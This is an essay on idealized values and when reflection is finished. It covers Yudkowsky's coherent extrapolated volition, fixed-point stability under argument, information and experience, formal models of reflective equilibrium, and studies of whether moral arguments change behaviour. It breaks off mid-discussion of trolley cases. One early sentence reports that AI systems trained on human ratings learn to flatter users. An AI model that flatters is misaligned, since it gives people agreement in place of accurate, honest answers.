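# Stability of values under argument, information and lived experience

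## Idealized values and the question of when reflection is finished

Idealized values are the values a person would hold after some specified improvement of their knowledge, reasoning or experience. Moral philosophers have used the idea since at least Henry Sidgwick in 1874 to explain how people can be wrong about what is good for them. Since 2004, some AI researchers have also used it to say what a very powerful AI should try to bring about. Both groups describe an idealization procedure that leads from a person's current values to their idealized ones. The procedure has to end somewhere, and a natural suggestion is to end it when the values stop changing. Whether that works depends on what the procedure may include: arguments, new facts, or experiences such as parenthood or a serious illness.

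### Why not go by what people want now?

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man, Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two closed boxes. Fred asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. A friend who knows this and gives him box A does what Fred asked without helping him.

Yudkowsky gives four accounts of what went wrong. The first is that Fred will be disappointed when he opens the box. The second is that he will look back and wish he had chosen the other one. The third is that he wanted the box with the diamond all along, and "box A" was only his guess at which one that was. The fourth is that he would have asked for box B if he had known the one relevant fact. The fourth account also provides a method, which is to change only what Fred knows and see what he asks for. In the diamond example, it hardly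 matters which account one prefers, since all four lead to box B.

Ignorance of a fact is only one way to go wrong, though. A man who spends his weekends keeping his dog happy, not knowing that the dog is a machine with no inner life, is in Fred's position, and he would stop if someone told him. A woman about to pay for a new kitchen already knows that the same money, given to a malaria charity, would probably save several lives. Another fact wouldn't move her, but she would give the money away if she pictured those lives clearly or met the families. A third person thinks that nobody may let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that anybody may buy such a suit when the money could have saved a child abroad, and that the two cases don't differ in any way that matters. These beliefs can't all be true, and it takes reasoning to find out which of them the person would give up.

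Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later encyclopedia entry on Yudkowsky's proposal, gives another example, a campaigner against green shoes who believes he acts out of goodness but would stop if he saw how much bitterness toward their wearers motivated him. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, the philosopher David Sobel (2009) mentions a person who has never tasted pineapple and has no wish to, but would love it, and the obvious remedy is for that person to try some.

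An operation is anything a procedure may do to a person's values, such as supplying a fact, presenting an argument or adding an experience. A procedure that could only supply facts would help Fred and the dog owner but do little for the rest of these people.

Mistaken values matter more with AI, because a system powerful enough to shape the future could make a present mistake permanent. Arbital's entry gives the example of ancient Greeks who build a superintelligence and have it promote glorious deaths in battle. Yudkowsky points to segregated buses, which were within living memory when he wrote, and expects later generations to view some ordinary practice of today the way people now view slavery.

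Present preferences may conflict with one another. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, point out that people say they want accurate and honest AI systems, yet when they rate answers they reward agreement more consistently than correction, so a system that learns from the ratings learns to flatter. Kazeev and Phan would hold an AI to fixed requirements of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness rather than have it work out anyone's idealized values. But idealization is meant to resolve the conflict they describe between what people reward in the moment and what they would stand by.

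### An objection to idealizing at all

The philosopher David Enoch thinks that people who ground value in desire aren't entitled to idealize those desires. Sobel reports his argument, which compares desires to a watch. Charging a watch's battery helps someone who wants to know the time, because there is a correct time and a working watch tracks it. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, there would be no point in charging the battery, since any reading would be right. Desire looks similar. If a person's desires make things good for her, it's hard to see why the desires of an improved version of her should overrule the ones she has. And if the improved desires are better because they track some truth about her good, then that truth determines what is good for her, rather than her desires.

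Sobel answers that idealization has a plainer purpose, which is to correct for people often being wrong about what the options they desire are like. The idealized person gets more information and experience so that her desires respond to what an option would really be. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The tester cleanses the palate between flavors and varies the order, and nobody needs to know beforehand which flavor that is.

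This seems right about Fred and about the pineapple. It is less convincing about the person with the drowning child and the suit, who may fully understand the options and still has to decide which belief to drop. If the purpose of a procedure is to know what an option would be like, a procedure that leaves out experience may fall short of that purpose.

### Handing the job to an AI

Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition or CEV, is that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up farther together. "Coherent" means that the AI acts only where those wishes largely agree. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would on reflection want not to be turned into paperclips, but there is no such agreement about pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips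 and leave the choice of toppings alone. "Extrapolated" means that the AI uses a model of people's minds to predict what they would want after reflection. The programmers don't write down the values, and nobody has to go through the reflection themselves.

Asked how the AI would make that prediction, Yudkowsky described changes to a person's mind whose combined result the AI would estimate: adding new knowledge, having the person think for a year, and having them grow up for fifty years. These roughly correspond to information, argument and experience, though fifty years of growing up would also bring plenty of facts and arguments. Arbital's entry gives a different list for the individual case: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge along with some self-control. It includes nothing that corresponds to the fifty years, so the two procedures could produce different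 values for the same person.

Philosophers who idealize values are usually trying to define a person's good, while CEV is a way of finding out what to do. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author who signs as crazy88 compare CEV with theories of a person's good from Sidgwick, John Rawls, John Harsanyi and Peter Railton. On Railton's theory, for instance, a person's good is what a fully informed and clear-headed version of the person would want the actual person to want. A definition like that has to give a plausible answer in every case, and one bad counterexample can refute it. For CEV, a reasonable approximation may be enough, and Muehlhauser and crazy88 take this to shield it from some of the standard objections. That may be so, but unlike a definition, the approximation would guide an AI's actions, errors included.

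### When has a person reflected enough?

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) separates three problems in specifying what an AI should aim at: deciding what the target should be, finding out what humans want, and handling changes in the target. Idealization deliberately creates the third problem by changing a person's values, on paper or in simulation, to see what they become, so it needs a rule for when to stop.

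One way to decide when reflection is finished is to set a deadline. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which deals with AI systems whose users' preferences shift as they interact, judges a course of events by whether the person endorses it at a final time *T*. It acknowledges that the verdict depends on *T*. Someone who regrets a decision after a month may be glad of it after ten years, and nothing about the person singles out the month or the decade. Longer deadlines don't help much, because if a thousand years of thought would be good, it's hard to say why two thousand wouldn't be better.

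Another rule is to take the person's word for it. Yudkowsky recommends this between friends. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept his answer. Yudkowsky's reasons are that humans are bad at predicting where someone else's reflection would lead, and too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. He doesn't extend the rule to an AI, which he thinks needs different precautions.

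If there were a truth about what to value that didn't depend on anyone's attitudes, reflection could stop when it reached that truth. But people who think that idealized values determine what we should value have no independent truth to check the result against.

The remaining option is to treat reflection as finished when it produces no further change. This rule requires neither a fixed end date nor advance knowledge of the right answer, and there seems to be no point in continuing if more reflection would not change a person's values. Yudkowsky uses a similar rule to explain how an AI could find out what people mean by "wiser" without circular reasoning. The AI asks what a person would mean by wisdom if they knew more and thought faster, puts the same question to that wiser person, and repeats. The process, he writes, "can iterate into a steady state."

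Philosophers have an older version of this idea in reflective equilibrium, a term from Rawls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a person who adjusts general principles and judgments about particular cases until they agree with each other. The entry's 2021 version says that in the best equilibrium we are "un-inclined to revise any further", but that there need be no assurance that an equilibrium is stable, because something new may turn up. A comment on LessWrong, *A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”*, criticizes the use of the phrase for both a temporary state of coherence and a final one. It adds that nobody knows whether a given human's moral judgments would settle at all. They might settle differently depending on the order in which the person considered the arguments, or keep changing forever.

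Several writers doubt that reflection has a definite endpoint. *Positive Alignment* (2026) restates CEV's reasons for distrusting current wishes but declines to assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* imagines a person reflecting in ideal comfort, with a superintelligent adviser and virtual-reality experiments on copies of themselves, and argues that even then a completely open mind might never finish. At some point the person has to commit to something. If so, ending reflection is partly a decision, and someone who waits for their values to settle could wait indefinitely.

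Even if the values do stop changing, the rule is still incomplete, because whether values change depends on what they are exposed to. Values are reflectively stable if they stay the same under the operations that reflection is allowed to use, which makes them a *fixed point* of those operations. The same values may not be stable under a different set of operations.

### The childless person

A woman who has no children might rank independence above raising them because she likes being able to change cities for a job and having her evenings free.

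Her friends argue that she already accepts other ties that limit her freedom, such as a demanding job and an aging father, and that her idea of independence suits a person of thirty-five better than one of seventy. She thinks this through, grants a point or two, and keeps her ranking. She would still keep it after hearing every other possible argument. Her values have passed the *argument test*, which means they survive reasoning from what she already knows and has lived through.

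Next she reads the research on parents, including how their sleep, income and friendships change and how satisfied they report being at different ages. Some of it surprises her, but her ranking stays the same. It has therefore also passed the *information test*, which covers new facts that someone can state in words or figures.

Then she has a child and reverses her ranking, putting raising the child above the independence she used to defend. Her earlier values have failed the *experience test*, meaning they changed once she had experienced parenthood rather than just heard about it.

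A procedure that uses only arguments and facts ends with the woman ranking independence first, while one that also includes parenthood ends with her ranking her child first. She can reach either ranking without a reasoning error or a false belief. Suppose that, as a mother, she reviews the same arguments and studies and keeps her new ranking. Both rankings have then held up against the same arguments and information, one before the birth and one after it.

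Yudkowsky's four accounts all led to the same box for Fred, but they don't agree in her case. She isn't disappointed and doesn't wish she had chosen otherwise, but she might have said the same at the end of a life without children. It would be a stretch to claim that she had wanted a child all along. It is also hard to say what fact she was missing, since she had read the research.

One can reply that she did lack a fact, namely what it is like to love a child of her own, and that no study could have taught it to her. On this view, her old ranking was the same kind of mistake as Fred's guess. One can also reply that having the child corrected no mistake and only changed her priorities, in which case it's unclear why her earlier self should defer to her later one.

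An AI acting on a woman's idealized values while she was still childless would have to decide which of two rankings of her values is the stable one. No argument or fact would shift the ranking she holds now, but after having a child she would hold a different one and defend it just as well.

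## What it means for values to be a fixed point

The childless woman's ranking was stable under arguments and facts but not under parenthood. Stating exactly what that means takes a little notation. Let v be a person's values at some moment. Applying an operation o to them gives o(v), the values the person has afterwards. If o(v) = v, the operation changed nothing. For a collection S of operations, the set of fixed points is

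Fix(S) = {v : o(v) = v for every o in S}.

The word "every" is strict. Values that survive nine of the ten operations in S are not in Fix(S).

Suppose T contains every operation in S and some others. Values in Fix(T) are unchanged by every operation in T, and therefore by every operation in S, so they are in Fix(S) too. Adding operations can therefore remove fixed points but never create them. If S is empty, all values are stable, including those of someone who has never reflected on them. If S contains even one operation that changes whatever values it is applied to, no values are stable. "Stable" has no definite meaning until S is specified, so two people who agree that only stable values count can still disagree widely about which values those are.

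### A worked example

This example represents a person's values as a single number from 0 to 1, the weight she gives her own projects relative to other people's needs. The operations in the example are invented.

After argument A, a long course of moral philosophy, only the weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 look defensible. Any weight moves to the nearest of these, or to the lower one if it is exactly halfway between two. Information I is about how much good her time and money could do for others. It moves 0.8 to 0.5 and leaves 0.2 and 0.5 unchanged. Experience E, such as nursing a dying parent, moves every weight to 0.2.

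With argument alone, the weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 are all fixed points. Adding information removes 0.8, and adding lived experience removes 0.5. Only 0.2 is left, so one might conclude that this is the weight she really endorses.

But there is a second experience, F, the exhaustion of having put other people first for years. It moves 0.2 to 0.5 and leaves 0.5 and 0.8 unchanged. Now 0.2 fails because of F, 0.5 fails because of E, and there is no fixed point.

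| Operations in S | Fix(S) |
|---|---|
| none | every weight from 0 to 1 |
| A | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 |
| A, I | 0.2, 0.5 |
| A, I, E | 0.2 |
| A, I, F | 0.5 |
| A, I, E, F | none |

In the two rows that add a single experience, each experience produces a unique answer, but the answers differ. So a single surviving fixed point is weak evidence that a procedure has found what someone values. It may only mean that whoever drew up S stopped adding to it when one fixed point was left.

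One could object that E and F can each happen only once, since nobody nurses the same parent twice. The process then ends, but only because no experiences are left, and the final weight depends on which came last. Another repair is to count her memories as part of v, so that E has no further effect on her once she has been through it. Fixed points then exist again, but they include both 0.2 and 0.5, reached through different histories, so this repair doesn't restore a single answer either.

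### Other things people mean by "stable"

A value can be a fixed point and still be irrelevant to a particular person because she would never reach it. Whether a value is fixed depends only on the operations, but whether a person reaches it also depends on where she starts. Under A and I, 0.2 and 0.5 are equally stable. A woman who starts at 0.9 moves to 0.8 after hearing the argument and then to 0.5 after receiving the information, and repeating A or I will not move her to 0.2. Someone who starts at 0.3 ends at 0.2 and stays there.

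It also matters whether a fixed point survives small pushes. Suppose an operation doubles the distance between a person's weight and 0.5, up to the limits of 0 and 1. A weight of exactly 0.5 is a fixed point, but a weight of 0.51 becomes 0.52, then 0.54, and reaches 1 after six rounds. With Argument A, by contrast, if a bad week moves someone from 0.5 to 0.6, hearing the argument again brings her back. Nobody's values are exact to two decimal places, so no actual person will stay for long at a fixed point where any error grows.

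Errors can also end reflection too early. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, a LessWrong post about designing safe AI, gives the example of someone trying to reconcile a belief in preserving human cultures with a belief in individual freedom. Balancing the two is hard, and dropping either one at any point makes the task much easier. Once dropped, a value is unlikely to return. A process that stops when nothing changes will stay in the first stable state it reaches, even if it got there by mistake.

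No one has heard every argument, so a person's values can only be tested on a sample. If they have survived forty arguments, they are in the fixed set of those forty, which is at least as large as the fixed set of all arguments. Testing on a sample may therefore make values look more stable than they are, but never less. One failure is enough to show that values aren't stable, while surviving any number of arguments in a sample doesn't show that they are. Still, surviving forty varied and powerful arguments is better evidence of stability than surviving forty versions of the same one.

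Passing each test once isn't enough, for the same reason that S has to be named. In the example with both experiences, the weight 0.2 passes A, I and E, and the weight 0.5 passes A, I and F. Together they pass all four tests, but neither weight is stable. Or suppose a woman has settled at 0.5 after the argument and the information, and a new experience lowers her weight to 0.3. Her earlier passes were for a weight she no longer holds, and although A doesn't change 0.5, it lowers 0.3 to 0.2. She therefore has to go through the arguments again, then the facts, and then ask whether the experience would still affect her.

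A procedure that aims at a fixed point should therefore stop only after a complete round in which no operation changes anything. Any late change means the person has to start again, which is manageable if each operation is an argument that takes an afternoon, but very hard if the operations include raising a child.

### Narrow and wide reflective equilibrium

Moral philosophers encountered the dependence on S when they tried to say what reflective equilibrium requires. John Rawls and Norman Daniels, who did most to develop the method, distinguished a narrow version from a wide one.

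In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person changes her initial judgments only a little to make them fit her principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who thinks that rationing medical care by age is as bad as rationing it by race. Going through cases, she notices that everyone ages but people don't change race, so a rule that treats the old and the young differently, applied over whole lifetimes, need not leave one person worse off than another. She may come to accept rationing by age under some conditions. She would have really changed her mind, but without facing any serious rival to her moral outlook. A utilitarian and a libertarian could each revise their judgments this way and reach different narrow equilibria.

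The wide version requires the person to consider much more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she considers rival principles and the arguments for and against each. She also considers devices such as Rawls's original position, an imagined choice of principles for a society by people who don't know what place they will have in it, and background theories, from accounts of personal identity to economics and psychology. All her initial judgments are open to revision. Rawls's full standard was that she should consider every set of principles to which she might plausibly conform her judgments, along with all the relevant philosophical arguments for them. He doubted that anyone could get that far, and in practice he tested his theory of justice against a sample of a few familiar alternatives.

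Roughly speaking, the operations of the narrow version are a subset of those of the wide one, so an outlook can be in narrow equilibrium but not in wide equilibrium. Daniels and Rawls saw that agreement among a person's beliefs counts for little until we know what those beliefs have withstood. The encyclopedia's list covers the argument test and the information test very thoroughly, but a person could take in everything on it at a library, without having to live through any of it. So someone could complete even Rawls's impossible version and still be in the childless woman's position.

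### What happens when a computer does the reflecting

Critics have long complained that "equilibrium" is a metaphor. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, replaced it with a procedure that a computer can run. Their model starts from a fixed list of sentences and the logical relations between them. An imaginary person has a set of commitments, which are the sentences she accepts, and a theory, which is a set of principles drawn from the same list. The model gives each combination of commitments C and theory T a score, relative to the commitments C₀ she started with:

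Z = α₁ · account(C, T) + α₂ · systematicity(T) + α₃ · faithfulness(C, C₀)

Account measures how well the theory's implications match the commitments. Systematicity is higher when few principles imply many sentences. Faithfulness falls as the person abandons commitments she began with. The three weights are zero or more and add up to 1, and the method doesn't fix them.

The program keeps the commitments constant and finds the theory with the best score, then keeps that theory constant and finds the best commitments. It repeats the two steps until neither changes anything. The end state is therefore a fixed point in the sense defined above, with the two revision steps as S. The process always ends because the number of possible states is finite and the score never falls.

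One of their examples has seven sentences. The first implies the third, fourth and fifth and contradicts the sixth. The second implies the fifth, sixth and seventh and contradicts the fourth. The person begins by accepting the third through the seventh, which is consistent but untidy. In the run they describe, the program first picks a theory made of the second and third sentences and adjusts the commitments to match. It then drops the third sentence from the theory, because a simpler theory counts for more than accounting for one stray commitment, and later drops it from the commitments too. After that nothing changes, and the person is left rejecting the fourth sentence, which she started out believing, and with no view about the third. However, an end state built around the first sentence scores just as well, and a random choice between tied options decides which of the two she reaches,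 so the same starting beliefs and rules can lead to two different fixed points.

A fixed point may not be the best available by the model's own score. When Beisbart and colleagues ran the procedure from 500 random sets of starting commitments, 95 percent of the fixed points had the highest possible score. With 500 random choices of the weights, 88 percent did. In the other runs, the person could not raise the score by changing only her theory or only her commitments, so she would appear to have finished reflecting, even though a different combination of the two would have scored higher.

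Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested four variants of the model on lists of 12 to 18 sentences and over a broad range of weights. The two variants that could adjust only one sentence at a time reached the best state less often than those that searched more widely, and did worse as the list grew. That is a little worrying, since people also revise their views piecemeal and have far more than 18 of them. No variant performed best on every measure, and the results depended heavily on the weights.

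Simulations with the model also show how far reflection brings different starting points together. One large set included 2,444 pairs of random starting points on the same topic where each start led to exactly one full equilibrium (a top-scoring state in which theory and commitments match perfectly). Only 648 of the pairs, about a quarter, reached the same one. Reflection still reduced the variety of positions, since on a typical topic, around 870 different starting sets that reached a full equilibrium ended in only about 22 distinct ones.

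*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) presents a different model, in which ten agents consider cases one at a time, more as philosophers do with thought experiments. A case is a string of yes or no answers about its features, such as YYYN. An agent's principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the number of features in which another case can differ from the central one and still fall under the principle. For some cases, the agent also has an intuition to accept or reject the case. When an intuition conflicts with the principle, the agent can suppress the intuition, postpone the case, change the central case or change the tolerance.

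Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed the model so that every agent is certain to reach an equilibrium. They did this partly by not letting agents reopen a case once they had classified it, and by removing the intuition from any case that an agent had postponed. When the ten agents started with different principles, they reached close to ten different equilibria. Starting them all with the same principle brought them closer together, but they still diverged, especially when they had more intuitions, because each conflict was another occasion to choose differently. Even agents with the same principle, the same intuitions and the same order of cases could reach different equilibria. The agents came close to agreement only when they shared the starting principle, the habits for resolving conflicts, the ranking of features, the number of intuitions and the order of the cases.

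These agents never talk to one another, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that conversation would make them converge much faster. The lack of conversation matters less when idealizing one person's values, because the ten agents could be ten simulations of her, all starting from who she is today. The definition of a fixed point relied on each operation having one result, o(v). If she could reasonably respond to a conflict in four ways, there are four possible results, and her values are securely fixed only if none of the four would change them.

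Both models cover only argument, in a very simplified form. Adding facts and experiences might reduce the spread of outcomes, since more operations can only remove fixed points. It might also remove every fixed point, as the numerical example showed.

### Why self-approval is cheap

Someone whose values have settled may look back on how they formed and approve of the whole process. That approval confirms little, because it is very easy to produce. A man brainwashed into caring only about a leader's glory will probably be glad of it, because the brainwashing made him serve the leader and he now thinks nothing else is worth doing. If a process is legitimate whenever the person it produces endorses it, then nearly any process that is thorough enough is legitimate.

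The numerical example has the same problem. Experience E moves every weight to 0.2, so 0.2 must be a fixed point of E. A brainwashing session that moves every weight to 1 likewise has 1 as its fixed point. The notation doesn't distinguish nursing a parent from being brainwashed, so including the first in S and excluding the second requires a reason other than the stability of the result.

The person may not be able to choose the operations well herself, because she may be undecided about which kinds of reflection to trust, or may favor one that would shut out inconvenient facts from the start. Her idealized self can't choose them either, because that self doesn't exist until someone has chosen the operations. A rule that accepts any procedure whose product would choose it again would also accept brainwashing, since the brainwashed man would choose it again. Disapproval is more informative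 than approval, because a woman who comes out of a process wishing it had never happened to her has at least given a reason to leave it out.

Daniels addressed a milder version of this circle in moral theory. Suppose someone believes that nobody should be very badly off, and defends a principle to that effect by appealing to a theory of free will. If her only reason for accepting the theory is that it fits her original belief, the theory adds no support. Daniels therefore required background theories to rest at least partly on judgments other than the ones the principles are meant to fit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, one critic finds this requirement superfluous, because a person who invented her background beliefs to fit wouldn't be following the method. But the brainwashed man is sincere and hasn't invented anything, and every consideration he can find does support what he now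 values.

Yudkowsky similarly wants CEV to be consistent under reflection. Before asking what Fred's idealized values recommend, the AI would ask whether Fred wants a given desire to count toward them. To ask either question, it needs an initial definition of idealization, which the programmers have to supply. Yudkowsky allows that different initial definitions "may fall into different self-consistent attractors", end states that are each consistent under reflection and can be reached from a range of initial definitions. They may also all lead to essentially the same end state. He doesn't claim to know which, and he suggests that the AI could survey the possible initial definitions and their end states to see whether one clearly stands out.

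If several end states remain, each the best by its own criterion, he is content with any of them as long as people end up in what he calls a nice place to live. That is a sensible thing to want, but the standard doesn't come from self-consistency, and the rival end states may well imply different views of which places are nice.

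## Stability under argument

Testing values by argument requires less from the outside world than testing them by information or experience. The person considers her existing beliefs and values in new combinations and draws new conclusions from them, without learning new facts or having new experiences. In principle she could do this alone, although other people usually spot the problems in her views before she does.

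Real arguments usually combine reasoning with facts. A case for giving to charity normally includes the price of a mosquito net, and a case against eating meat describes how farms work. If a reader changes her mind, it may be because of the facts. A strict test would give her the facts first, wait for her values to settle, and then add the reasoning. The main experiments on moral argument don't separate the two, so they measure the effect of argument mixed with some information.

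### How an argument changes values

Some arguments expose an inconsistency in a person's values. For example, a man believes that adults may take whatever risks they like with their own bodies, but he also wants to ban boxing because it injures boxers. Once he notices the conflict and can't find an exception he is willing to defend, he stops supporting the ban.

A single principle can also have an implication its holder never considered. For example, someone who thinks we should maximize average happiness has to accept that having a happy child is bad if everyone else is even happier. She might find that absurd and give up the principle.

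Other arguments show that two cases are alike. The philosophers Matthew Lindauer and Peter Singer wrote one about trachoma, an infection that blinds people in poor countries. A $25 donation can prevent this blindness, and most parents would pay $25,000 or more to save their own child's sight. Lindauer and Singer argue that a distant child's suffering must matter more than a thousandth as much as one's own child's.

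A belief can also lose credibility when its origin proves suspect. A man thinks his sister's husband is untrustworthy. Asked when he began to think so, he remembers it was the week the husband got a promotion that the man himself had wanted. He can no longer treat his suspicion as evidence against the husband, though he may still find good grounds for it.

None of these arguments determines which belief a person must give up. The man who wanted to ban boxing could have kept that view and extended it to mountaineering. He gave it up because, even before anyone argued with him, he cared more about freedom than about preventing injuries.

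### Why passing is weak evidence

The philosopher Bernard Williams discusses a Henry James story in which Owen Wingrave's family urge him to join the army because his male ancestors were all soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. His values pass this argument test easily, but only because argument recombines attitudes that a person already has, and Owen has none that support his family's case. A man who cares about nobody outside his own village would pass just as easily if the argument were about strangers.

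The arguments a person hears depend on when she lives and whom she talks to. A Roman slaveholder could have had an answer to every argument he had heard against slavery, but he had probably heard very few.

A person may accept a premise without having had the experience that would make them give it more weight. A healthy man of twenty-five agrees that years of chronic pain are very bad, and then reasons about whether hospitals should spend more on relieving pain or on prolonging life. Someone who has lived with such pain could accept the same premises, reason just as carefully and reach the opposite conclusion, because she gives more weight to how bad the pain is. Further argument may never reveal this difference in weight.

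The word "recombines" may understate what argument can do, however, because people don't have a full list of what they care about. A woman might say that only human beings matter morally, then hear about a man torturing a cat for fun and discover that she objects for the cat's sake, a commitment she had all along without knowing it. The changes can also be large. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that reflection could convert someone to the worldview of Marx or Nietzsche, and Rawls thought that a person's sense of justice might or might not change radically.

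*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) mentions that the primatologist Jane Goodall and Ingrid Newkirk, a co-founder of People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, both credit Singer's philosophy book *Animal Liberation* with making them vegetarians. The book also describes farms and laboratories at length, so facts as well as arguments helped persuade them. A clearer case is the philosopher who abandons average happiness as a goal after thinking about the happy child. She has learned nothing new about the world, so only the argument can explain her change of mind.

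### Imagination as part of deliberation

Williams told Owen's story in "Internal and External Reasons" (1979), an essay about what it takes to have a reason to act. He argued that a person has a reason to do something only if she could come to it by deliberating from the motivations she already has, which include her loyalties, projects and emotional habits as well as her desires. He later described this as having a "sound deliberative route" from those motivations to the action. If Owen has no such route to enlisting, he has no reason to enlist, whatever his family say.

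Williams interprets the route broadly. It includes correcting false beliefs, so a man who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to drink the petrol he mistakes for gin. The route therefore covers part of the information test as well as the argument test. Deliberation can involve finding means to an end, but also fitting several projects into one life or working out what would count as an entertaining evening. It also includes imagining what an outcome would be like, through which a person may gain or lose a desire. Williams saw no fixed boundary between rational thought and inspiration or conversion.

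The woman who was about to pay for a new kitchen would have given the money away if she had pictured the lives it could save. Her values pass the argument test if it allows only inferences, but fail if it also allows vivid imagining.

The childless woman is harder to classify. Suppose she spends a month imagining the broken nights, the first words and the school run, and ends up ranking a child above her independence. By Williams's standard, she may have reached a mother's values through deliberation. But she had to imagine all this from memories of nephews, friends' houses and films, and she cannot check it against actual motherhood. Imagination can therefore bring some of what experience teaches into argument, but how much depends on what the person has already lived through. Anyone designing an idealization procedure has to decide how much imagining counts as argument.

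### Does argument change conduct?

The best evidence comes from a study of students' lunch receipts. Schwitzgebel and colleagues divided students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One read a ten-page essay by James Rachels against eating factory-farmed meat, discussed it for fifty minutes and could watch a short film. The other did the same with an essay by Singer on giving to charity. Before the study, Schwitzgebel expected no detectable effect on what students bought, while his colleagues Cokelet and Singer expected a substantial one.

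Cokelet and Singer were right. About a week later, 43 percent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the charity group. The researchers also had campus food receipts for 495 students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, roughly the price of a meal, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 percent in the meat group and stayed at 52 percent in the charity group. Hardly anyone became a vegetarian, but many students bought a little less meat. Purchases made with a $10 restaurant voucher showed no difference between the groups, though students redeemed only a third of the vouchers.

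Students who had read Singer's charity essay, with its case against spending on luxuries, were *less* inclined to say that they would avoid such spending than students who had not read it. They may have resented being challenged, or seen more clearly what they would have to give up.

It is unclear whether the argument caused the change in the meat group's lunches. The correlation between thinking factory-farmed meat unethical and buying meat was very weak (−0.13). All the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians, and Schwitzgebel told Scientific American that he suspected social influence had the largest effect and rational argument the smallest. His co-authors thought reason played a larger role.

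Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer then ran a second study to find out, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), in which all 730 students read the Rachels essay. This time most of the teaching assistants ate meat, and only half the students saw the film, which contains footage from factory farms. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 percent, and the rise was about the same with or without the film. The share of meal-sized purchases containing meat fell from 51 to 42 percent, but barely changed in a comparison group who hadn't taken the classes. Students whose assistants ate meat cut back about as much as those with vegetarian assistants, which counts against one version of the social explanation.

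The film may have mattered more for what students bought. Students who saw it went from 51 to 37 percent, and those who didn't went from 50 to 47 percent, a drop small enough to be chance. When snacks and drinks were included, the group without the film also declined, but only just beyond what chance would explain, and the researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students. If the pattern is real, reading and discussion were enough to change what students said they believed, and graphic footage helped to change what they ate. Which of these counts as a change in values depends on whether we judge people's values by what they endorse or by what they choose.

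It is less clear how long the change lasts. In the first study the effect persisted for at least several weeks with no sign of fading, and the pandemic prevented a longer follow-up of the second. Schwitzgebel and colleagues also describe an experiment by the economist Andrew Jalil and others, who gave students a talk on the climate effects of meat and the health benefits of eating less of it. Meat fell from about 58 to 54 percent of those students' purchases and was back near its old level by the end of the academic year. But in a 2023 follow-up covering three years, Jalil's group reported a lasting reduction. The talk was mostly facts, so the results are better evidence about the effect of information than of argument. The psychologist Nina Strohminger was wary of the first Riverside result and told Scientific American that another nudge might reverse it ("Easy come, easy go"), which would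 mean the students' new habits were no more stable than their old ones.

Newer studies haven't settled how long the effect lasts. In *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption* (2025), 102 British students watched a video in exchange for a free formal dinner. About 20 percent of those who saw a film on the environmental or ethical case against meat chose the plant-based menu, compared with none of the control group, but the choice was for a single meal.

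Experiments on charity also mostly measure a single decision. Schwitzgebel writes in Nautilus that he and two other philosophers tried several times to write arguments that would make people give more, and failed. He and the psychologist Fiery Cushman then held a contest, which Lindauer and Singer won with the trachoma argument. Readers of the five finalist arguments gave an average of between $3.32 and $3.98 out of a possible $10 bonus, compared with $2.58 among readers of a passage from a school science textbook. In *Comparing the Effect of Rational and Emotional Appeals on Donation Behavior*, Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues found that a version of Singer's argument about a child drowning in a pond did about as well as an emotional appeal.

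Schwitzgebel and Cushman, with Kirstan Brodie and Jason Nemirow, later tested all 90 contest entries on about 9,000 people. *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving* reports that arguments did better when they mentioned children, named a specific benefit or stressed how much good a small sum could do. Answering objections didn't seem to help, though a philosopher would expect it to. In an early analysis in Schwitzgebel's *What Types of Argument Convince People to Donate to Charity?* (2024), the six entries that moved from concern for someone near to concern for someone far away raised $3.85 on average, against $3.38 for the rest. Several of the six had other appealing features, though, so this form of reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

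In *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving*, Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath (2025) consider the evidence on rational appeals inconclusive. In one of their experiments, some participants read figures that made a charity look highly effective, and others read figures that made it look barely useful. Both groups gave roughly the same amount. If participants had treated the figures as reasons for giving, the first group should have given more.

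If someone's values change after she reads an argument, they appear to fail the test of stability under argument. But she may have responded to a mention of children or the mood of the room rather than to the reasoning. This problem gets worse if a persuasive AI chooses the words.

### When the order of cases changes the answer

If arguments persuade people by their content, the order in which people consider two cases shouldn't matter much. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested this on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 other academics. They used versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In Switch, flipping a switch diverts the boxcar onto a track where it kills one person. In Push, the only way to save the five is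 to shove a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. Drop replaces the shove with a lever that drops a person onto the track.

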